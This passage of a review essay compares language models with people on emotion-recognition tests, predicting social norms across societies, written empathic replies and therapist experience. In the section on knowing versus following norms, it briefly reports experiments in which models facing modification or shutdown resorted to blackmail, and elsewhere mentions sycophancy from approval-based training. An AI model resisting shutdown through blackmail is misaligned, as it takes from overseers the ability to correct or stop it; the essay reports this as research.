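A model could also score well because the test and its answers were in its training data. The original eyes test may well have been, since researchers have cited it more than 8,000 times. The multiracial version offers a check, because it first appeared online in April 2024 and, according to Strachan and colleagues, GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. They gave this version to 400 people and ran the model on it 200 times, and the model still did better. Akben and colleagues found that its lead over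 people was 19 points on the old test and 21 points on the new one. If the model had relied on remembered answers, its lead should have shrunk.

The new photographs still involve the same kind of task, and turning the pictures upside down had a much larger effect. When Strachan and colleagues did this with the original test, people's scores fell by about 15 points and GPT-4o's by more than 50. On the upside-down multiracial version, GPT-4o scored below chance. It often mistook threatening eyes for scared ones, which people hardly ever did. OpenAI warns that its models have trouble with rotated images, so this may be a weakness in processing pictures more than in understanding emotions. Even with upright pictures, though, GPT-4o was more accurate for white faces than for others, while people showed no such difference.

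There is only indirect evidence on whether the models saw the written tests' items in training. Publishers' websites show all the items from three of the five tests, and the models outscored people by 26, 18 and 18 points on these. The items in the regulation part of the Geneva test are protected by copyright, and the models' lead there was 30 points. If the models had memorised answers, their lead would have been larger on the published tests. But the tests also differ in other ways, including in what people had to report, so this is only weak evidence against memorisation.

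Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. They told it the correct answers to the items it had got wrong, then asked it to invent similar items and decide the right answers itself. They adjusted their instructions until the results had the required form. To check whether the model had just reworded old items, they had 434 people compare its 105 scenes with the originals. For 88% of the new scenes, the raters saw no close resemblance to any original. The scenes with a close match included one about a flatmate who leaves dirty dishes around (the original had a housemate who leaves a mess in the kitchen) and one about a woman who is anxious about flying.

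Another 467 people then took an original test and ChatGPT-4's version of it. They scored 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions overall, but the gaps were much larger on some individual tests. On the emotion management test, they scored 69% on the original and 93% on the new version, which contained many very easy items. On the test of blended emotions, they scored 68% on the original and 47% on the new version. People who did well on an original also tended to do well on its counterpart, with an average correlation of 0.46, so the two versions probably measure similar things. The new scenes were slightly less varied, judging by the smaller number of groups people sorted them into.

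This shows that ChatGPT-4 can invent plausible scenes and usually attach answers that people accept, which goes beyond recognising old items, but it does not show that models can solve unfamiliar items, because only people took the new tests. The low score on the blended emotions may mean that the items were hard or that ChatGPT-4 marked the wrong answers as correct. Telling these apart requires a standard that does not come from the model.

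### Newer models and harder items

The models in these studies are now old. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus) on 137 items set in everyday Chinese situations. For each item, the test-taker ranks three responses from best to worst. Only the experts' exact order counts as correct, so guessing would give a score of about 0.17.

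The models averaged 0.751, and fourteen Chinese adults with a university education averaged 0.704. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored almost 0.79, probably higher than all fourteen people, since the people's scores were close together, but outscoring fourteen people is an easy standard to meet. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.711, barely above the human average. Experts set the rankings, so the result means that the models agreed with experts somewhat more often than ordinary educated people did. It doesn't show how the models compare with the experts.

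The models' lead was also uneven. They scored 0.956 on using emotional information, such as working out why someone is upset and how to respond, while people scored 0.827. On communication, the models scored 0.428 and people 0.518, and the three best people were 24 points ahead of the models. The two models with the highest overall scores did worst on communication.

One communication item describes a first meeting. Every person and model ranked the correct response first. Another option was to bow at 180 degrees, which ten of the fourteen people ranked last but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second every time. When asked to explain, GPT-5.5 interpreted the bow as a sign of politeness, while one human participant thought it an implausible breach of real-world custom. The mistake would fit a model that has read a lot about bowing as a sign of respect but has never seen anyone try to bow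 that far.

Only 12 items test communication, and they are divided among six abilities, so a single odd item can have a large effect. On conversations over several turns, Claude Opus 4.7 got every item right and Qwen3.6-Plus got none. Familiarity may also have affected the scores, because Qi and colleagues adapted all 12 items on using emotions from existing material but wrote five of the 12 communication items from scratch. But people also did worst on communication, so these items may simply be harder.

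*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that models struggle to identify hidden emotions. Experts wrote the 480 test items in both English and Chinese. In English, GPT-5 identified openly shown emotions 60% of the time but hidden ones only 32%, and none of the nine models exceeded 38% on hidden emotions. In one scene, a senior colleague calls a proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it, and the proposal's author asks whether he has any specific suggestions. The expected answer is aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models chose grievance. It is hard to judge how serious such errors are, because some readers might agree with the models and the results include no human scores.

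Lv and colleagues also had judges compare the models' replies in emotional conversations. The judges often did not prefer the replies of the models that did best on the fixed-answer items. GPT-5 had one of the highest test scores but came eighth of nine in English conversation and last in Chinese. Kimi K2 answered only 47% of the English test items correctly but came first in English conversation. In one Chinese conversation, a woman described making a candlelit anniversary dinner. Her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then gave her a list of possible solutions.

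## Judging what is acceptable in everyday situations

Social norms are the mostly unwritten rules about which behaviour suits which situation. For example, singing is acceptable in church but not in a lift. Consensus scoring is less of a problem for norms than for emotions, because what most people in a society find rude is more or less what is rude there, whereas most people can be wrong about what a woman in a photograph feels.

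*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) makes the most literal claim that models surpass individuals. The researchers combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, praying audibly and taking a selfie, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a family dinner and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the average rating of a scenario counted as the right answer.

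The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating a group of Americans would give each scenario on this scale, to up to two decimals. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the answers. These estimates differed from the real averages by 0.68 points on average, less than the ratings of any of the 555 people did. Three newer models did almost as well.

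| Model | People with a larger error | Average error | People with a larger error (whole numbers) | Average error (whole numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 0.68 | 99.6% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 0.76 | 98.7% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 0.81 | 97.8% | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 0.87 | 96.0% | 0.95 |

The last two columns make the comparison fairer, because people could answer only in whole numbers. When the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's estimates to whole numbers too, the model still beat 553 of the 555 people. Its unrounded estimates beat all 555. A model better than 99.5% of Americans would have only about a 6% chance of doing that.

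### Mistakes that the models share

Some of GPT-4.5's errors were large. It gave reading in church a 2.73, while people's average was 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, whereas the model treated reading as a private activity that disturbs a service. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated reading in church too low, but GPT-5 rated it too high. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema below 2, while people gave it 4.00. Mumbling sounds bad in general, but during a film it is the considerate way to speak. The researchers acknowledge that these explanations are guesses.

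The three newer models corrected some of GPT-4.5's mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room almost five points too low, while the newer models came within about one point. But on the ten scenarios that GPT-4.5 got most wrong, the newer models erred in the same direction in 24 of 30 ratings.

Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), with an average of 0.49. By Kish's formula for correlated errors, averaging four such models is equivalent to averaging about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more models would not raise that number much above two.

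### When people also estimate the average

A flaw in the study, which its authors admit, is that the models estimated the average rating while the people gave their own opinions. Suppose half of Americans rate kissing at the cinema at 2 and the other half at 7. The average is 4.5, so a model that answers 4.5 has no error, while everyone who answers honestly is off by 2.5 points, even someone who knows exactly how the country is divided.

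Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared norm is, not their personal taste. That is probably true of belching at a job interview and less true of kissing at the cinema. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the comparison favoured people because their own answers defined what was correct (*LLM knowledge of social norms*, 2025). But the correct answer was the group's average, and each person was compared individually with a model told to aim for that average.

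The same four researchers removed this flaw in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026). They asked 320 people to estimate the average ratings of the same scenarios and compared their estimates with those of six models. The models still clearly beat the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if each behaviour were simply right or wrong, even when estimating an average. The unequal instructions therefore don't fully explain the models' lead in the first study.

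When the researchers mention this result in a later paper, however, they claim only that models were more accurate than most participants, so some individuals may have matched or beaten them. The evidence that a model outdid every person still comes from the first study, where the participants were not trying to estimate the average.

The follow-up also found that averaging people's estimates helped greatly, because people made different mistakes. Averaging several models' estimates helped little, since different models made similar mistakes, as did repeated runs of the same model. Groups that combined people and models did substantially better than either alone.

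Unrelated errors partly cancel, as they did among Galton's visitors. If the people's average and the models' average were each typically off by 0.6 points in unrelated ways, averaging the two would cut the typical error to about 0.42. Adding people would not have helped if the models had already learned everything people know about norms, so the 320 participants must have known things the models had not learned, even though most of them individually did worse than the models.

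Mixed groups have also done well on other tasks. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) studied answers to headlines that tend to bring out prejudice. They found that simply averaging several models' answers could make bias worse because the models were too similar. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that groups of 2 to 16 that mixed people and models beat groups of only one kind. It also describes a forecasting experiment in which models became 17% to 28% more accurate after they learned the median human forecast.

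Models have done less well against individuals on some related tasks. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments*, asked both people and models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether most other people would. The best of 34 models outscored 64.5% of the 2,046 people, and 24 models scored below the median person. These models are older than GPT-4.5, so the results are weak evidence about what current models can do.

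The scoring also measured something different, because a model had to share the majority's view as well as predict it. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree. It lost points for the first answer, although its knowledge of other people's views was right. On yet another task, noticing whether a text raises a moral issue, models ranked on average in the top quarter of human annotators, according to Kozminski University's *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?*

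### Norms outside the United States

An American average is an easy target for models trained on a lot of American text. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey covered 15 behaviours in 10 situations, rated on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

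Eriksson and colleagues again compared the models' estimates with individuals' own ratings, the method that had favoured models in the American study. In the average society, GPT-5 beat only 55% of respondents, though it beat 5% in one society and 94% in another. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, beating 82% on average, but its results ranged from 17% to 99% across societies.

Part of the problem was calibration, as all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. They were much better at predicting which behaviours a society finds more acceptable than others. Depending on the model, their ratings had an average correlation with people's of 0.86 to 0.91 in Western societies and 0.76 to 0.79 in African ones. A model that rates shouting as less acceptable than talking will do fairly well on this measure almost anywhere.

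The models were much worse at judging how societies differ. Their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. For each scenario, the researchers also measured how well the models identified which societies were stricter. The models' average correlations with the real ratings were between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing but only 0.07 for talking.

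Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in behaviour that some find vulgar. This would meet the condition for skill selection in Abreu and colleagues' experiments, where a model could follow the people who knew a subject only if they wrote more about it. Travellers and novelists have written a lot about where couples may kiss in public, but few people have recorded where it is acceptable to read a newspaper.

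When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave ratings closest to its estimates for Australia. But depending on the model, people in 3 to 23 other societies gave ratings closer to these default ratings than Americans did.

Asking the models in the local language helped somewhat, but not always in the right way. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the models reproduced those differences in either English or Arabic.

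The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed. The researchers compared the survey with one from about twenty years earlier and asked the models to estimate ratings for both periods. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65% of scenarios. The other three scored between 46% and 52%, which is worse than the 56% they would have scored by always guessing that people had become more permissive.

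The survey's participants were not representative of their countries, and on average 70% of each sample were students. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students and compared its answers with students' ratings, its accuracy hardly improved. GPT-5's errors were smaller in richer and more developed societies, though accounting for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied removed most of this difference.

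Research on moral values has found a similar weakness. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of people's moral values with surveys of 90,802 people in 48 countries. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the models overestimated how much people care about moral concerns in countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The main tests used older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The newer models in Eriksson and colleagues' study instead overestimated how strictly people judge everyday behaviour.

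None of this shows that people know more about foreign norms than models do. Mohammad Atari, one of Zewail's co-authors, told Dolan that people are also bad at judging other groups' moral values. Eriksson and colleagues did not ask anyone to estimate ratings for the other 89 societies, and a Swede would probably estimate Benin's badly. A model could know less about each society than its inhabitants do and still know more about all 90 together than any person. That would be a real advantage, but someone in Benin would still learn more about what the neighbours will think from another neighbour than from the model.

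### Disagreement within a society

An average can hide disagreement within a society. If half the guests at a wake find a joke about the dead man offensive and the other half find it comforting, their average rating suggests that everyone is indifferent. Knowing that the guests disagree is more useful for behaving well there than knowing the average. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, found that people's judgments agreed less in same-country contexts than in contexts involving other cultures, which suggests that one national label would not describe those judgments well.

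Whether models capture such disagreement depends on how researchers ask. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 727 Americans rate the morality of 144 short scenarios from −4 to 4. The researchers first asked each model for its own rating 500 times and treated the answers as a simulated population. This was consistently among the weakest methods, because a model's answers vary much less than people's do. Asking the model what share of people would choose each rating, or how widely the ratings would spread, generally worked better.

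So models have more information about disagreement than their own answers show, but that information is limited. GPT-5's estimates of the spread correlated at 0.53 with the real spread, while its ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings. Ordinary users also seldom ask a chatbot for a distribution, so someone who asks whether a joke would be all right at a wake will usually get one answer.

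Dillion and colleagues also tested two models on a survey about family life in 32 countries. GPT-4.1 was most accurate for the United States and least accurate for Japan, but Denmark and France were also in its bottom five. Meta's Llama 3.3 was most accurate for India and South Africa. On these questions, at least, the models were not consistently more accurate for Western countries than for others.

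If models were less confident when they were likely to be wrong, people could use that to decide when to overrule them. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives calibration as the first condition for a team of people and models to outperform either alone. Calibration here means that team members are more confident when they are more accurate. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-5 was less confident about scenarios on which people disagreed, but its confidence was unrelated to the size of its errors. GPT-4o-mini was slightly more confident when its errors were larger.

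### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Norms also govern how people respond when someone breaks a rule. If a man swears at a family dinner, his relatives have to decide whether to rebuke him, change the subject or laugh. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) examined models' predictions of what people feel and do in such cases. The models predicted more punishment and intervention than people reported, and less effort to repair the situation. A chatbot with this bias might tell the man that his family is angrier than it is, or advise his sister to confront him when most people would let it pass.

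An accurate rating of how appropriate the average American finds swearing at dinner is of little use to a man who has already offended his relatives by doing it. He knows he should not have sworn and needs to know what to say next. That depends on which relatives he offended, what they are like, and sometimes whether he is willing to apologize, and the rating does not include this information. Estimating such ratings is the part of social skill where an average is most useful, and where learning from millions of people should help most.

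A system may also know a norm and not follow it. Häggström thinks a blog post by three members of Strimling's team confuses knowing norms with being inclined to obey them. He cites experiments in which models that faced modification or shutdown resorted to blackmail, and he has little doubt that they knew this was against social norms. The 555 scenarios measure only whether a model can tell what people would think of a behaviour.

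## Written sympathy rated against people's

Writing to relatives one has offended takes a different skill from judging what was out of place. Researchers usually test this writing skill by giving a chatbot and people the same message from someone in distress. Other people then rate the replies, often without knowing who wrote which. In these studies, "empathic" describes how a reply comes across to its readers, whether or not the writer felt any empathy.

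Studies are unusually consistent in finding that readers prefer chatbots' replies to people's. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 19 effect sizes found in a review of this research, *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), favoured AI. The average effect was a g of 0.54, meaning that AI replies were rated 0.54 standard deviations higher on average. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of an AI reply would be higher than one of a human reply about 65% of the time, so many human replies are still rated above the typical AI one.

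The gap is larger in healthcare. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found that AI scored higher in 13 of 15 comparisons, while dermatologists scored higher in the other two. Across the 13 studies with data that could be pooled, the average gap was 0.87 standard deviations in AI's favor, or about two points on a ten-point scale.

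Some of the human answers were weak. In one study, raters found 4.6% of doctors' answers to strangers on the forum Reddit empathic, compared with 45.1% of ChatGPT's. Doctors answering medical questions for free probably spend little time on sympathy. Howcroft and colleagues also found that 14 of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures of empathy, often a single question, and that none asked the patients themselves to rate the answers.

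### ChatGPT against crisis responders

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, tested AI against more skilled people. They wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of good experiences and five of bad ones. Five volunteers from a Toronto crisis helpline, all trained to support callers, each replied to every account. ChatGPT, running a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, wrote five replies to each.

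In the main experiment with these responders, 247 people read all ten accounts, each with one human reply and one from ChatGPT. They rated each reply on whether it reflected the account writer's emotional state, was compassionate and was impersonal, and then chose the better one. On a scale from 1 to 5, ChatGPT averaged 4.08 for compassion and the responders 3.47. Among the 126 people who did not know which replies came from ChatGPT, the gap was 0.83 points, and they chose ChatGPT's reply 74% of the time. Its lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

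In a further experiment, 58 people rated how understanding, validating and caring the replies were. ChatGPT led on all three, by the widest margin on caring. These qualities explained only part of its lead in compassion.

Training gave the responders no visible advantage over ordinary people. For two other experiments, the researchers paid ten online participants to write replies and used only those from the five whom seven team members judged most compassionate. Readers rated these replies no less compassionate than the responders'. ChatGPT's replies also outscored the participants', by 4.08 to 3.50 in the first experiment. The responders were trained for telephone calls, in which they can use their voices and hear how the caller reacts, so a single written reply probably leaves out much of what they do well.

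The experiment shows that ChatGPT writes better-liked replies than the average of five trained people, but it does not compare ChatGPT with the best of the five. Even beating all five would not show that ChatGPT surpasses every individual, because a system better than only 80% of crisis responders would beat five random ones about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

### Whether sympathy has an average

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Thornton (2026) attributes results like these to an effect similar to the wisdom of crowds. Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science that this effect "wears off the sharp edges of individual human responses".

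The analogy with Galton's ox is imperfect because the ox had a true weight that guesses could fall above or below, and a consoling reply has no such value. One good letter to a widow may tell a story about her husband and another may invite her to dinner on Thursday, and there is no midpoint between the two.

The voting version of the theory avoids this problem because a vote picks one letter instead of averaging two, but it still needs a standard for what counts as a lapse. Readers seem to share one to some extent. In *HEART*, a test of supportive conversation described below, human raters agreed about 80% of the time on which of two replies was better. Northwestern University (2026) reports that language models judge empathy in written conversations almost as well as experts do and much better than other people, which would be impossible if experts had no common standard. But the shared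 standard is for what sounds empathic, and a reply that meets it may still not help.

The same polish could also come from preference training. In a common version, the training raises the scores of the chatbot's replies while penalising it for moving far from what it learned in pretraining. The ideal result gives each reply a probability proportional to

p₀(reply) × exp(r(reply)/β),

where p₀ is the reply's probability after pretraining, r is its predicted score with readers, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back.

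Suppose 40% of people tell a widow that at least her husband is no longer suffering, and 10% mention something she said about him. A vote among these writers picks the first reply. If readers prefer the second reply enough that its score is 3β higher, preference training multiplies its relative probability by e³, or about 20, making it about five times as likely as the first. This would also be a crowd effect, but it would come from readers choosing between replies instead of writers producing them.

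Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing the same model before and after preference training. They would give the earlier version a post and the start of a reply, have it finish the reply at several temperatures, and ask readers to compare the results with people's replies. If Thornton is right, the earlier version should beat most writers at low temperatures and do no better than the average writer at temperature 1. If the polish comes from preference training, the advantage should appear only in the later version. Models that have only been through pretraining often repeat themselves at very low temperatures, so the test would need to account for that.

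Thornton's explanation could also be tested without AI. Researchers could collect a hundred people's replies to one post, find the reply most similar to the others, and ask readers to rate them all. If readers rated the most typical reply no higher than the rest, that would count against Thornton's explanation. Ovsyannikova and colleagues used a finished chatbot, so their results fit either explanation.

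### One template for most replies

Gueorguieva and colleagues looked at what the replies contain. They defined ten tactics:

- expressing one's own feelings ("I'm so sorry to hear that")
- encouraging the person
- validating their feelings
- giving information
- paraphrasing what they said
- helping them see the situation differently
- sharing a similar experience
- giving advice
- offering help
- asking questions

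In the first of two studies, three models and a group of people with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Readers again preferred the models, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Human annotators then marked which phrases used which tactic, which turned each reply into a sequence of letters. The researchers looked for a pattern that would describe as many replies as possible. It begins

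X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

where X is an expression of feeling, P paraphrasing, V validation, E encouragement, A advice and I information. A question mark means that the step is optional, and a plus sign means one or more of the tactics in the brackets, in any order. A typical reply might say it is sorry, restate the problem, call the person's feelings understandable and then give advice. The full template continues by alternating between blocks of comfort and blocks of advice, and a reply may stop after any block.

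This template fitted 83% to 90% of the models' replies, depending on the model, and 40% of the people's. Where it fitted a model's reply, it covered 85% to 92% of the text. The researchers had found the template in these same replies, so they tested it again on 1,000 new posts, comparing newer models' replies with each post's top-rated Reddit comment of at least 100 words. It fitted 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of the Reddit comments.

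The models' replies in the first study look much like the result of a vote. People and models used mostly the same tactics, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between how often each used them. But the models exaggerated people's habits. People paraphrased in 91% of their replies and gave advice in 89%, while GPT-4 Turbo did so in 100% and 96%. People shared an experience of their own in 17% of replies, and the models never did. Lowering a model's temperature also makes common choices more common and rare ones rarer.

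The second study fits less well. The writers of 68% of the Reddit comments described a similar experience, so a vote among them would have kept this tactic. The models' replies are much more like those of people who have studied psychology than those of people who answer strangers online, although the internet surely has more writing by the second group. This suggests that later training also shaped the replies. Developers may also have discouraged chatbots from claiming experiences they never had. Reddit's readers had voted for these comments, so people can like being told "the same thing happened to me" when it is true.

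That one tactic probably explains much of the difference between 6% and 60%. The template does not include sharing an experience, asking a question or offering help, so a comment that opens with the writer's own divorce cannot match it, even if the rest is ordinary.

A standard reply works less well when the trouble is unusual. Suppose a man writes that his brother has died and that he feels nothing. He may be in shock, they may not have spoken for twenty years, or his brother may have been cruel to him. A sensible friend would ask why he feels nothing. In the first study, no model asked a question in more than 11% of its replies, and the usual sequence of validation and advice would require guessing the reason.

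Gueorguieva and colleagues print a reply to someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm. It gave six numbered suggestions, including time limits, deep breathing and jumping jacks. The last was to see a therapist, but only if the anger became too much to handle. Most of this advice would suit anyone who gets angry at games, but self-harm makes the case different.

The template fixes the order of the tactics but not the wording, so a reply could still fit an unusual case. Asking for a single reply also discourages questions because nobody will answer them, so a better test would continue the conversation.

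### Replies within a longer conversation

*HEART* (2026) provides partial evidence from 300 conversations between a person seeking support and a supporter, each cut off at an emotional moment. Twelve people, including some clinicians, and sixteen models wrote the supporter's next message. Each message was limited to one to three sentences so that the models could not win by writing more. In comparisons between a model and a person, human raters chose the model's message 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, with the rest tied.

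In the overall ranking, eight models placed above the human entry and eight below it. GPT-5 came first, and its lead over the human entry corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. Three people completed each conversation, but it is unclear how good the people in the human entry were. The entry is labeled "Best Human" in the ranking but "Average Human" in the description of the methods, where it is then defined as the highest-scoring of the three. AI judges also contributed to the results. Several of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose own model came second.

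The ranking also includes the original supporters' messages from these conversations, which came last. The gap between them and the new human messages was larger than the gap between the new human messages and GPT-5's. The original supporters were crowd workers who had brief training and replied live. How well people do in such comparisons therefore depends heavily on who writes and under what conditions.

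As in Gueorguieva and colleagues' studies, people used a wider range of strategies, while models relied on reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement. This difference mattered most in 20 conversations that the researchers had rewritten to make the person seeking support angry or hostile. People more often named the tension or set limits, whereas models tended to repeat the reassurance that had worked elsewhere. The leading models did better than people in ordinary conversations but only matched them in these. Twenty conversations are too few to measure the difference well, but one would expect this weakness in replies built on common cases.

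*HEART* also gives a reason to worry about training chatbots on automated judgments. The AI judges agreed with people about 79% of the time, but when they disagreed, the AI judges more often favoured warm messages that ignored the details of the conversation. A chatbot trained on such judgments would be rewarded for sounding kind even when it ignored those details.

Everyone in *HEART* wrote only one message, so nobody had to deal with its effects in a later one. Quartz (2026) makes a similar objection to research on chatbot empathy, arguing that a single good reply does not show whether a chatbot could support a patient through months of treatment.

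### When readers know who wrote the reply

Telling readers that a reply came from AI usually lowers its ratings. In the experiment with crisis responders, ChatGPT led in compassion by 0.83 points among readers who did not know the source and by 0.38 among those who did. Readers who knew still chose its reply 62% of the time.

The effect can be larger for people who receive a reply to their own troubles. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote about their own difficult situation and received a reply from Bing Chat or from a person. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard, as long as they believed a human had written them. When the labels were correct, people felt equally heard by both, as Ovsyannikova and colleagues report. In another experiment the paper describes, people were willing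 to wait much longer to get a reply from a human instead of an immediate one from AI.

Festor and colleagues found little sign of this penalty in their own experiments. They showed people advice about a possible break-up, 50 pieces written by humans and 50 by GPT-4, with labels that were sometimes false. In the first experiment, with 641 participants after exclusions, GPT-4's advice averaged 4.02 out of 5 for quality and the human advice 3.58. Labelling GPT-4's advice as human rather than AI raised its rating by only 0.22 points, and the overall effect of the labels was not statistically significant. Readers also thought GPT-4's advice showed more understanding and motivation to help, but there was no clear difference in whether the author seemed to have had similar feelings or experiences. The researchers had picked the texts that earlier readers found most human, so some participants may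 not have believed the AI label.

*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) offers a rational explanation for why people value the same words less when they come from AI. When a person shows empathy, the recipient learns something about how close the two may become and whether that person will offer support later. A midnight message from a sister suggests that she would also come to the hospital, while the same message from a chatbot gives no reason to expect that kind of help.

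The psychologist Molly Crockett distinguishes "thin" from "thick" empathy. Thin empathy is roughly saying the right things, while thick empathy belongs to a relationship in which someone puts time and effort into another person. Crockett has called comparisons of human and AI empathy rigged because they limit people to writing generic replies to strangers.

The studies measure how well people write to strangers, which may be a poor guide to how well they comfort a friend. If a message helps partly because of who sent it, a chatbot can't provide that part of the help by improving its wording. A clumsy text from the sister may do more good than a perfect one from a stranger, even though she is no better at writing than the stranger.

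Inzlicht and Cameron, in *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, reply that writing to strangers is not an artificial task, since thousands of people seek help on Reddit's medical forum and others like it. They also accuse Crockett of comparing chatbots with an ideal friend, when real friends and therapists are sometimes tired or distracted. This is a good reason to compare AI with the support people can actually get, but it does not show that AI matches good support from someone close. Inzlicht and Cameron themselves say they would probably get more from a beer with a colleague than from ChatGPT. They add that AI's advantage may fade as people grow bored with its predictable replies, and the template makes this more plausible.

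In the earlier article *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) set aside whether a chatbot can really be empathic and ask whether recipients benefit. They cite evidence that people disclose more to a machine because they worry less about being judged, and feel as good afterwards as when they confide in a person. They also warn that people might get used to tireless sympathy and find ordinary friends disappointing, or that a chatbot might validate harmful behaviour. Approval-based training can encourage such sycophancy. Thornton compares the benefits to placebo effects and argues that even clear benefits may not justify using AI for empathy, but this argument leaves open how much AI helps people.

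### Whether readers feel able to cope

In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) tried to measure an effect on the reader. They collected advice for someone who has received an abusive comment on social media. The comments ranged from "You're an idiot" to "You deserve to die". The advice came from 604 laypeople, 216 mental health professionals with an average of almost 15 years' experience, and four models.

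Another 431 people imagined receiving one of the comments and read three replies to it, one from GPT-4o, one from a layperson and one from a professional. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their ability to cope at 5.45 after GPT-4o's reply, 3.83 after the professional's and 3.96 after the layperson's. They also felt more heard after reading GPT-4o's reply. The results were similar among the 239 participants who had experienced online harassment themselves, and differences in the replies' length did not explain them.

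This comes closer to measuring help than an onlooker's rating, but the participants were still imagining the situation, and people who feel able to cope may not manage to. The questions also favoured model replies, which contained 5.6 coping strategies on average, compared with 1.3 in human replies. One question asked whether the reply helped the reader make a plan of action and follow it, and a list of suggestions would score well on that almost by definition.

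The advice also differed. About 65% of the models' suggestions were to engage with the problem, for example by reporting or confronting the harasser or by seeking support. More than half of the professionals' suggestions, and about three quarters of the laypeople's, were to avoid it, for example by ignoring or blocking the person. Someone who reads a plan for answering back may well feel stronger than someone told by a psychologist to block the account. Bergner and colleagues did not test which of them would be better off a week later, which depends on how the harasser responds.

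## Counsellors: whether many conversations make a person more skilled

The strong claim about breadth assumes that people get better at handling others by dealing with more of them. Therapists are a good test of this because they spend their careers talking with people in distress, and some clinics measure whether those people improve.

### Therapists' results over the years

*Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) uses 18 years of records from the counselling centre of a large American university, covering 170 therapists and 6,591 patients. Before each session, patients answered 45 questions about their distress, relationships and how they were coping with work or study. Between their first and last scores, patients improved by an average of 0.94 standard deviations, about as much as patients in clinical trials.

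Therapists' later patients improved slightly less than their earlier ones, the opposite of what we would expect if experience helped. Average improvement fell by 0.012 standard deviations for each year of experience, which the researchers translate into one fewer success among 148 patients. Over ten years, the decline would come to about an eighth of the usual benefit. The researchers also found a small decline when they counted experience in patients instead of years.

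Harder cases probably don't explain this. The centre assigned patients mostly by which therapist had a free slot, and the result held after the researchers allowed for patients' initial distress, the length of treatment and the number of patients each therapist had. A bigger weakness is that half the therapists had less than 2.6 years of data, so the study is a poor guide to a thirty-year career. *Does practice really make perfect?* (Germer, Weyrich and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with other data and again found largely no link between experience and outcome, according to FORRT's replication atlas.

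Some therapists did improve. The trend was upward for 67 of the 170 (39%), but many of them had seen few patients, so many of these trends could be due to luck. The researchers' statistical model separates real differences between therapists from chance, and its estimates imply that about a quarter of the therapists were getting better, if the real trends follow a bell curve.

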